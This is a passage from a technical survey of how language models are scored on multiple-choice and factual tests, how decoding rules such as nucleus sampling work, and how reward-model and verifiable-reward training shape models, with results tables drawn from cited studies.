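| Test | Guessing | No question | Raw probability | Per-token average | After division |
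|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 50% | 56.0% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| HellaSwag (endings) | 25% | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC, easy part | 25% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

Division was the best method or tied for best on 62.5% of the 16 sets with this model, and on a larger share with most of the smaller models. The size of the gain depends heavily on the test. On OpenBookQA, the option that is most likely without the question is right only 10.6% of the time, well below chance, so any method that penalises such options will do well there, whether or not paraphrases compete. On HellaSwag and the easy part of ARC, that option is right much more often than chance, and division lowers accuracy because it discards this clue. Holtzman and colleagues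 explain that many correct answers in the easy part of ARC are stock phrases, and that a program wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag, so those endings often sound odd on their own.

To test whether competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA. In the original version, a model scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, it scores "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Because the model scores the same words for both options, paraphrases of those words can't take probability from only one option. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the correct option's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original version, but left it at about −12 in the reversed version.

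Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason raw probability does worse than division. Their accuracy figures support this less clearly than the example does. With raw probability, only four of the eight models did better on the reversed questions than on the originals. The largest model scored slightly lower on the reversed questions (83.6%) than on the originals (85.2%), and well below the 89.2% it reached with division. The reversed sentences sound less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit of reversing them.

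### When competition cannot matter

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, set an upper limit on the effect of this competition by adding up the probabilities of all the listed options. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for every other string. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be only 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. Competition can change the answer only if the leftover probability is at least as large as the gap between the top two options.

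When the prompt lists the options, models assign little probability to other text. With lettered options and one solved example, the options received nearly all the probability in all six models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested. For instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions), when the prompt listed the options as text and included two solved examples, competition from other text could have changed the model's choice on at most 5% of the questions.

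Removing competition by listing the options in the prompt did not consistently make the models more accurate, which suggests that competition was not the main obstacle. Listing the options helped FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, the strongest of the six models, a great deal. But two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate when the prompt left the options out, and the accuracy of the other two hardly changed. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, listing the options without the question raised the options' total probability from 0% to 67% on average, while accuracy stayed close to chance. A model can evidently learn from the prompt which strings are allowed without getting better at choosing between them.

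Division always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the options, but usually made the strongest models worse when the prompt listed them. Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that division introduces another kind of competition, because an option that answers many different questions has a high probability even without a question and so gets a low ratio. They advise giving a base model only the question and using division, and giving an instruction-tuned model lettered options without division.

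Surface form competition is still a real and sometimes large effect, but these results are evidence against using it as a general explanation for wrong answers. The models and tests date from 2023 or earlier, but the limit follows from arithmetic and applies to any model.

### Scoring in current tests

Evaluators still haven't settled on one score. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the widely used Language Model Evaluation Harness, which offers raw, length-corrected and question-corrected scores. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) compares the Falcon models with several rivals using a different set-up each time, presenting ARC questions without answer options in one comparison and with them in another.

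The letter method is now very common. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a competition on Arabic and Islamic culture, used it so that option length could not bias the result. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) calls it the standard protocol for MMLU and ARC, and also scores the full options to check its main finding. A single study may use several methods. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses averages per token for story endings, letters for OpenBookQA and averages per byte for TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

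These choices affect the results. *Arkios* (2026), a report on a new English–Nepali model, gives accuracy with and without a correction for length. The correction lowered the score on the easy part of ARC from 68.5% to 64.2% and raised it on the hard part from 34.1% to 36.6%.

Much larger differences can arise between scoring the letters of the options and scoring their full text. Biderman and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model from 2022, got 72.4% on the easy part of ARC when they scored the text and 26.5% when they scored the letters. From the letter score alone, they might have concluded that its training data was worthless. Mistral-7B did better with letters on the hard part, getting 72.4% compared with 50.1% for text. The two general language models in Cinà's study of speech implants shared GPT-NeoX's weakness with letters.

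The method can even decide whether a change to a model looks good or bad. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compressed a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, by storing its weights in 4 bits instead of 16. They then gave both versions the same 2,000 questions, each with a correct and a hallucinated answer:

| Score | Change in accuracy after compression |
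|---|---|
| Per-token average | +9.8 points |
| Total log-probability | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| Letters, original order | −13.6 points |
| Letters, averaged over two orders | −7.3 points |

Compression changed which answer position the models preferred, which directly affects scoring by answer letter. Across eight models and several tests, the changes measured by scoring letters and by scoring full options had a correlation of only 0.10. If random noise were the only reason the two measurements differed, the correlation would have been about 0.77. All eight models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and larger models may be more consistent.

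### When the model was about to write something else

A program that compares a fixed set of options always picks one, however unlikely they all are. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that quoted an exam question ending with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right and allowed the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter "A" a probability of almost exactly 1, because it was about to answer the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹², yet the program could still rescale their probabilities to add up to 1 and report a forecast.

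Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at separating the questions a reader got right from those it got wrong. They scored 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Guo and colleagues then wrote the start of the model's reply, "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number had to come next, and the score rose to 0.62.

They recommend checking the total probability of the permitted options, the same sum that Wiegreffe and colleagues use. A low total is a warning but doesn't prove the score is useless. In another test, "True" and "False" together typically had a probability of about one in 10 billion or less, but comparing their probabilities still gave some indication of whether the model's answer was correct (0.66 on the same scale).

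### Scored answers and written answers

The same problem affects ordinary multiple-choice tests of chat models. A chat model may begin its reply with "The correct answer is", in which case the letters share only a little probability at the first token, and their order there may not match the letter that the model eventually writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores heavily misrepresent the written answers of instruction-tuned models. The scores also depended more on the format of the prompt and favoured particular options more strongly. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares the accuracy of both methods on MMLU:

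| Model | Letter with the highest first-token score | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama2-13b | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral-7b | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Even the close match for Mistral-7b doesn't show that the two methods agree on individual questions, since each could be right on some questions that the other gets wrong.

Newer models still show such gaps. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited tests of cybersecurity knowledge and compared two ways of getting answers from eight models: scoring the listed options and having the model write an answer. The median difference in accuracy was 2.8 points, but the largest was 40.9. Bondielli and colleagues also compared the two methods, in a side experiment with 51 models. Accuracy rose with model size at about the same rate under both, but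 the correlation between the two methods' results was only 0.54.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) argues for scoring because scoring gives the same result every time and no program has to find the answer in a reply such as "The correct answer is (c)". The paper also says that scoring reduces the influence of the order of the options, but Abbas and colleagues found that order still matters when the program scores letters. Biderman and colleagues note that many of the services that provide access to commercial models don't reveal the probabilities needed for scoring, so evaluators have to use the written answer.

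A written answer is also what a user would see, so it is the better measure of a chat model in use. But evaluators can misread it. In one of the tests that Berriche and colleagues audited, the program cut off every reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the program had no answer to grade. Letting the model finish and removing the reasoning before looking for the answer raised the model's score by 85.9 points.

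## Writing an answer instead of ranking answers

A model that can score candidates can also be used to write them, so no recogniser, translation program or test writer has to supply them. A program picks one of the possible next tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks the token that marks the end. Shannon generated his imitation English in much the same way, using word frequencies. The quality of the model's text depends heavily on the rule the program uses to pick each token.

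### Picking the next word

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model allows only five words after "For breakfast I had". The table shows how often each rule would pick each word:

| Next word | Model's probability | Greedy choice | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toast | 50% | 100% | 70% | 62.5% | 54% |
| eggs | 30% | 0% | 25% | 37.5% | 33% |
| porridge | 12% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 13% |
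| soup | 5% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| gravel | 3% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

Greedy choice always takes the most probable next word, so it can miss the most probable sentence. Suppose the next word is "toast" with probability 0.5 or "eggs" with probability 0.3. The most probable word after "toast" is "with", at 0.4, and the most probable word after "eggs" is "and", at 0.8. Greedy choice gives "toast with", which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, although "eggs and" has 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Beam search would find "eggs and" because it keeps several partial texts.

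The other rules draw a word at random. Plain sampling uses the model's probabilities as they are, so it picks "gravel" 3% of the time. Temperature sampling first raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring the probabilities before rescaling, which favours the likelier words. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature close to 0 works almost like greedy choice.

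Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable words and discards the rest. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top words whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, "toast" and "eggs" add up to only 80%, which is less than p, so the nucleus also includes "porridge". Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities.

Unlikely words are a bigger problem than the example suggests, because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Each unsuitable token may have a tiny probability, but if together they add up to 3% at every step, a passage of 200 tokens will contain about six, and the chance of getting none is only about 0.2%. Each one also becomes part of the context for everything that follows. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) calls these tokens the "unreliable tail" and proposes nucleus sampling to remove it.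 The paper criticizes top-k sampling because k is fixed. Hundreds of words may fit after "She was thinking about", but very few fit after "The Eiffel Tower is in", where a k of 40 would include many bad ones.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a mathematical reason why cutting off the tail works. It proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of text.

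### Why the most probable text is dull

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, with about 770 million parameters, continue the openings of web pages. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method and measured the probability the model assigned to them. They also counted the passages that ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Method | Perplexity | Ended in a loop |
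|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy choice | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search keeping 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

A perplexity of 12.38 means that the words people wrote had a typical probability of about 8%. Words picked by greedy choice had a typical probability of 67%. By the model's measure, greedy text is therefore far more plausible than human text, yet nearly three quarters of it gets stuck repeating itself. Given an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search named a Mexican university and then kept repeating the name. Plain sampling avoided loops, but it turned the unicorns into cattle that say "Lunch, marge." Its samples had a perplexity of 22.73. If GPT-2's probabilities had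 been exactly right, that figure would have been about the same as for human text, so the higher value shows that sampling chose too many unsuitable words.

Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it is repeated, so loops reinforce themselves. This held for nearly all the phrases they tried, including random ones. The prediction is reasonable, since a sentence that has already appeared three times on a page may well appear again.

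A better search would not help, because beam search had already found text to which the model assigned a much higher probability than the human version. When the search kept 64 or more partial texts, GPT-2 gave its highest score to stopping immediately, much as translation models often rank an empty translation first. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so human text keeps moving to less predictable and more informative words. They doubted that larger models with the same training objective would solve the problem.

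The most probable sequence can be repetitive even if people's tendency to avoid the obvious, which may be real, plays no part. For Eikema and Aziz's biased coin, for example, it is 100 heads in a row. For open-ended writing, a better goal is text about as probable as what people write. Nucleus sampling came closest to this, followed closely by top-k sampling with a k of 640. On a measure that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities, nucleus sampling scored 0.97, top-k 0.94 and plain sampling 0.67.

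Short factual questions are different because they have few acceptable answers. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) recommends searching for the most probable output when the task tightly constrains it, as in question answering, and sampling randomly when the task calls for variety. When the question was who wrote *On the Origin of Species*, GPT-2 assigned "Charles Darwin" a probability of 83.4%. Greedy choice would give that answer every time, while plain sampling would give a different one about one time in six.

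### Making a question into text to continue

A base model continues text, and a question alone doesn't show what kind of text it comes from. "What is the capital of Australia?" could come from a page that answers it, a list of quiz questions or a multiple-choice exam, so the most probable continuation may be another question. Adding "A:" after the question makes an answer more likely, and putting a few answered questions first also indicates how long the answer should be.

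*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), the report on GPT-2, explains why a language model can perform tasks by writing answers. A program for a single task needs only the probability of an output given an input. A general system also needs to know which task to perform, and the text it receives can specify that in ordinary language. The web already contains many tasks together with their solutions. For instance, one page in GPT-2's training data remarks that the word "perfume" is somewhat better in French and then gives "parfum".

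To get GPT-2 to summarize an article, Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end, internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read" that often introduces a summary. Leaving it out cut the average score for overlap with human summaries from 21.40 to 15.03. The cue changed what GPT-2 wrote, but the summaries were still poor, scoring only slightly higher than three random sentences from the article, which scored 20.98.

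OpenAI also tested GPT-2 on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, with example questions and answers in the prompt. It got 4.1% right, counting only answers that matched the expected wording. The smallest version of the model got less than 1%, no better than always giving the most common answer to each type of question. Systems that could look up documents got 30% to 50%. Alec Radford, who had considered himself good at trivia, tried 100 of the questions. He got 14 right and felt he should have got three more.

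GPT-2 was much more accurate when it assigned its answer a high probability. On the 1% of questions where that probability was highest, 63.1% of its answers were correct. Some of its wrong answers still looked plausible. It named California as the largest US state by land area, and Montana as the state on Montana's western border.

GPT-3 followed in 2020 with over 100 times as many parameters. The table shows its results on Natural Questions, along with those of DeepMind's Gopher and three smaller models, from *Scaling Language Models* (2021):

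| Model | Parameters | No examples | One example | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 44 million | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Small model | 1 billion | 2.4% | 4.8% | 8.1% |
| Small model | 7.1 billion | 6.1% | 10.8% | 16.5% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 10.1% | 20.1% | 28.2% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |

GPT-3's weights are the same whether the prompt has no examples or 64, so the model must already have stored much of what it needed for the extra correct answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* suggests that the questions, or the expected style of answer, differed from the text GPT-3 had trained on, and that the examples helped it adapt. Part of the difference also comes from how answers are marked. *Scaling Language Models* notes that even with examples, Gopher tended to add extra information, so many correct answers were counted as wrong.

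### Current accuracy, and the effect of the prompt

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) write in *SimpleQA Verified* that Natural Questions no longer separates the best models. Their replacement has 1,000 obscure questions, such as how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season. They removed questions that all the leading models they checked could answer. On this benchmark, Google DeepMind (2025) reported an accuracy of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

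On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a newer test covering subjects such as law, health and software engineering, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. It gave a partial answer or none to the remaining 9%.

These assistants have all had post-training, so their results don't show what text prediction achieves by itself. The base model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is a closer comparison with GPT-3. DeepSeek reports that the model scored 55.2% on SimpleQA Verified with 25 examples in the prompt, although those questions are meant to be much harder than the ones used to test GPT-3.

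Accuracy on set questions may not carry over to what a model writes freely. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had models from three families write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and other websites. They found that 68.4% were true and only about 1% were contradicted, but the remaining 30.5% had too little evidence to decide and could be either obscure facts or inventions.

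Rewording a prompt can also change the answer by affecting whether the model recalls a fact it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models and concluded that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in their test but often failed to recall them. A Google Research blog post of the same title, about the study, says that recall depends closely on the context in which the model learned the fact and suffers when the question differs from that context.

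Calderon and colleagues also found that letting a model reason before answering recovers many of these facts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) shows a similar gain for the post-trained version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 45.0% on SimpleQA Verified at its lowest reasoning setting and 57.9% at its highest. Reasoning adds text to the context, and some of it may be closer to the text in which the fact originally appeared.

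Prompts can also affect whether an assistant answers at all, because many decline when they are unsure. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page about its own runs of the test, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions when the prompt contained only the question. Epoch then added a short instruction saying the test was a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to less than 1%.

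Rewording even an easy question can change a model's answer. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes a test of whether models answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight variations. The best score was 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

### Why better prediction brought other abilities

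Predicting the next word sometimes requires working out an answer. After "17 × 23 =", the next number is hard to predict without multiplying. Predicting the name at the end of a detective story may require following the clues. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough language model would learn to perform the tasks it found in text in order to predict the text better.

They also gave a more formal argument. Training a model to answer questions minimises the loss on the answers, and training it on all the text minimises that same loss along with the loss on everything else. A model that predicts every part of the text as well as possible must therefore predict the answers as well as possible. The argument doesn't cover how quickly a real model with limited capacity will reach that point.

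GPT-2 came in four sizes, and the larger ones were better at predicting text and at tests that depend on context. In one of these tests, LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read at least 50 tokens of context. In another, it fills in a noun missing from a children's book.

| Parameters | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles | Last word of a passage | Missing noun |
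|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 37.50 | 45.99% | 87.65% |
| 345 million | 26.37 | 55.48% | 92.35% |
| 762 million | 22.05 | 60.12% | 93.45% |
| 1,542 million | 17.48 | 63.24% | 93.30% |

The cross-entropy loss fell by about 0.2 on average each time the model size doubled, which cuts the perplexity by nearly a fifth. The skills improved less evenly. Accuracy on missing nouns rose by almost five points between the two smallest models and then hardly changed, although the loss kept falling.

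A model can gain a rare skill with little change in its average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires a particular skill, and learning it raises the probability a model gives those tokens from 1% to 90%. The model goes from almost always failing at them to usually succeeding, and its loss on them falls by 4.5, but its average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.00045. Doubling the model's size would lower the average loss far more.

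*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base model had a lower loss than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on every set of held-out text the developers tried. But it scored 42.3% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 55.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which uses far more parameters for each token. The larger model probably has more room for obscure facts, which affect only a few tokens in ordinary text. Loss is still a good measure of overall progress in prediction, but developers have to test individual skills separately.

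### What next-word training can guarantee

Wyatt, Joshi and Salim survey the case against this kind of training in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025). They argue that it encourages choices that look good only locally, that early mistakes accumulate, and that models plan poorly. They cite path-finding tasks on which models reached 100% accuracy in training, when they were given the correct earlier steps, but failed completely when they had to produce every step themselves.

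The complaint about local choices is partly about greedy choice, which is a decision about how to use the model. By the chain rule, minimising the loss on each next token is equivalent to maximising the probability of whole documents. Wyatt and colleagues also cite evidence that models carry information about tokens beyond the one they are about to produce. Researchers could predict the next two or three tokens from the activity in the middle layers of the language model GPT-J.

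Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved that next-word training can produce coherence over longer stretches. Their theorem concerns tests for distinguishing a model's writing from real text. Each test receives the beginning of a real document and the next k tokens, taken either from the same document or from the model. The test outputs 1 if it detects a problem and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's text and for real text, averaged over positions in the documents.

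According to the theorem, training recurrent networks of just two sizes to the lowest possible next-token loss produces, with a probability of at least 90%, a model that passes all such tests up to a chosen size and running time. A model passes if no test has an advantage greater than a chosen number ε. The required model size grows at most in proportion to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the maximum test size, and doesn't depend on document length.

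The proof shows how to use a successful test to improve the model. Suppose a test flags 30% of the model's continuations but only 10% of real ones, an advantage of 0.2. Making the flagged continuations somewhat less probable and rescaling the rest brings the model closer to real text. In general, a test with advantage α can be used to lower the loss per token by at least α²/4k, and a slightly larger network can carry out the correction. So if training a slightly larger network lowers the loss by less than ε²/4k, no test can have an advantage greater than ε, and the developers can conclude this without knowing what the tests are.

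For example, suppose the training text contains only correct calculations of up to k tokens, and a small network can check them. The theorem then guarantees a model that rarely makes mistakes when continuing such text. But if the training text contains errors, a model that matches it will reproduce them at about the same rate.

The result doesn't apply directly to current assistants. It covers recurrent networks, whereas most large language models are transformers. It also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of that size, which ordinary training methods can't guarantee. Each test starts from real text, so the theorem doesn't cover unusual prompts or what happens after the model has written more than k tokens of its own. The theorem also assumes plain sampling, so it doesn't cover greedy decoding. A simple check for loops would identify GPT-2's greedy text, since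 74% of it ends in a loop, compared with 0.3% of human text.

The guarantee can also require a great deal of computing time, because the theorem's limit on the model's running time grows exponentially with k. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A person can easily write such a text by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A language model has to continue from the product, so it must find the factors, and no known method does this quickly for very large numbers.

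## Training on human ratings and checked answers

A base model will answer questions if given a suitable prompt, but developers want a model that answers without special prompting. They usually start with demonstrations, which are good replies that people write to many kinds of request. The model trains on these by predicting the next token, as before. But good replies take a long time to write, and training only on good replies gives the model no direct information about which replies are bad.

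Ratings help with both problems. The model writes two replies to the same request, and a person picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a number, called its reward, so that the difference between two rewards predicts the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Two replies with equal rewards should each win half the time. A reply 1 point ahead should win 73% of the time, and one 2 points ahead should win 88%.

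In the third step, the model writes more replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that maximising the reward alone would ruin the model, because if one reply had the highest reward, the model would score best by giving that reply every time. Even a perfect reward model would not prevent this, because the objective does not reward variety. Researchers have seen milder versions of this collapse in translation, summarising and programming, where the text became less fluent and more repetitive.

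### The penalised objective

Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new model, base model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for a reply to the base model's, averaged over replies that the new model writes. It is zero if the two models are identical. β sets how much reward is needed to offset a given divergence. In practice, the "base model" here is usually the model after training on demonstrations.

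The objective has an exact solution:

new probability = base probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the sum of all the products, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that this solution maximizes the objective, which can be rearranged as β × log Z − β × KL(new model, solution). The first term is the same for every model, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when the new model matches the solution.

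Suppose a question has three possible answers, with these base probabilities and rewards:

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1, the product for answer C is 0.1 × e², or 0.74. The three products add up to 2.15, so C's new probability is 0.34. The objective is then 0.77, compared with 0.50 for leaving the base model unchanged. Always answering C gets the full reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of 2.30, for an objective of −0.30. Halving β halves the penalty for moving away from the base model, and C becomes the most likely answer.

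An answer with zero probability under the base model stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models rarely give any string a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect, because training can reward an answer only when the model produces it. If a correct answer has a probability of one in a million and the model tries each question eight times per round of training, the answer will turn up about once in 125,000 rounds.

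### The reward as evidence

The solution has the same form as the noisy-channel rule, which multiplies a text's probability by how well the text explains a signal. Korbak and colleagues describe the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. B is three times as likely as C under the base model, but raters prefer C to B by odds of about 2.7 to 1, so at β = 1 B is only 1.1 times as likely as C under the trained model.

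Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives each answer a score of reward + β × log(base probability), apart from a constant. This is the speech recogniser's formula, with the reward in place of the acoustic score and β as the language-model weight. Raising β keeps answers closer to ordinary text and reduces the reward's influence.

The analogy is imperfect. An acoustic model estimates the probability of a recording given a transcript, whereas exp(reward/β) is not the probability of any observed data. Developers choose both the exponential form and the value of β. A recogniser also receives a new recording for each sentence, but a trained assistant gets no new evidence from the reward model when a user asks a question. The reward has already changed the assistant's weights, and it reflects what raters liked about other replies.

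Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing β and doesn't explain why, in an earlier study, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training. They also argue that the method works because of the penalty rather than because it maximises reward, since reward without the penalty leads to collapse, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning do well. Later training on checked answers makes this harder to accept as a general claim, because it often omits the penalty and still improves accuracy. However, the algorithms usually limit the size of each update, and developers can stop training early, so the model is still somewhat restrained.

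### Generating many answers and choosing one

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-n choice, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. This is rescoring, except that the language model supplies the candidates and another model chooses. With four attempts at the question above, the chance of getting at least one C is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, the same as after training with β = 1. But A is chosen only 13% of the time, because all four attempts would have to be A, and B is chosen 53% of the time. Best-of-n needs extra computation every time someone asks a question, whereas reinforcement learning needs it during training.

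In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model, the verifier, to choose among solutions to school mathematics problems. They first trained a generator on worked solutions, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct. The verifier learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose the one it ranked highest. The verifier helped a great deal once there were enough training problems, and a verifier with 175 billion parameters needed fewer of them than one with 6 billion.

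Some labels are wrong, because a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Choosing among 100 solutions also risks picking one that the verifier scores too highly, as happened with translation estimators.

### Training on checked answers

In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer by comparing it with a known result or running tests on the code. Reinforcement learning can then use a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, with no reward model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It became prominent with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

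A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model write several answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every answer gets zero, and in the standard version the model learns nothing from that problem.

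The reward depends only on the result of the check, so this training doesn't require example solutions. However, the model has to find a good solution itself before training can reinforce it.

### New ability or a sharper base model

Whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems, or only makes it more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, is disputed. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring what a model can solve at all. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

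| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled accuracy on a single attempt, but the base model solved more problems when both models had 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other model families and in programming and visual tasks. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that a trained model solved. They conclude that the base model's ability limits the trained model's.

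Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results, since many mathematics answers are small whole numbers. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model solved. On a set of school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing seems to explain little of the crossover on these problems, and it is even less likely to explain the results for programs, which had to pass a set of tests.

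The fall in pass@256 must come from how training works in practice, with few attempts per problem and one set of weights for all problems. The exact solution to the penalised objective would raise pass@k for every k, because with a reward of 1 for every correct answer, it multiplies the odds of being correct by exp(1/β) on every problem. Yue and colleagues also left out the penalty in their main experiments. When they added a very small one (β = 0.001), pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower, which the formula doesn't predict either.

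### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, sharpening the model directly should give the same improvement. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the base model's probability for each whole answer to the fourth power and rescaling. Low-temperature sampling does something similar one token at a time, but the results differ. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of the openings favours the second (0.6² against 0.4²), while squaring the probabilities of the whole solutions favours the first (0.16 against 3 × 0.04).

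Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximated this distribution. Their program repeatedly rewrote the answer from a random point onwards and decided whether to keep the new version mainly by comparing the base model's probabilities. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one final answer per problem:

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
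|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Whole-answer sharpening | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

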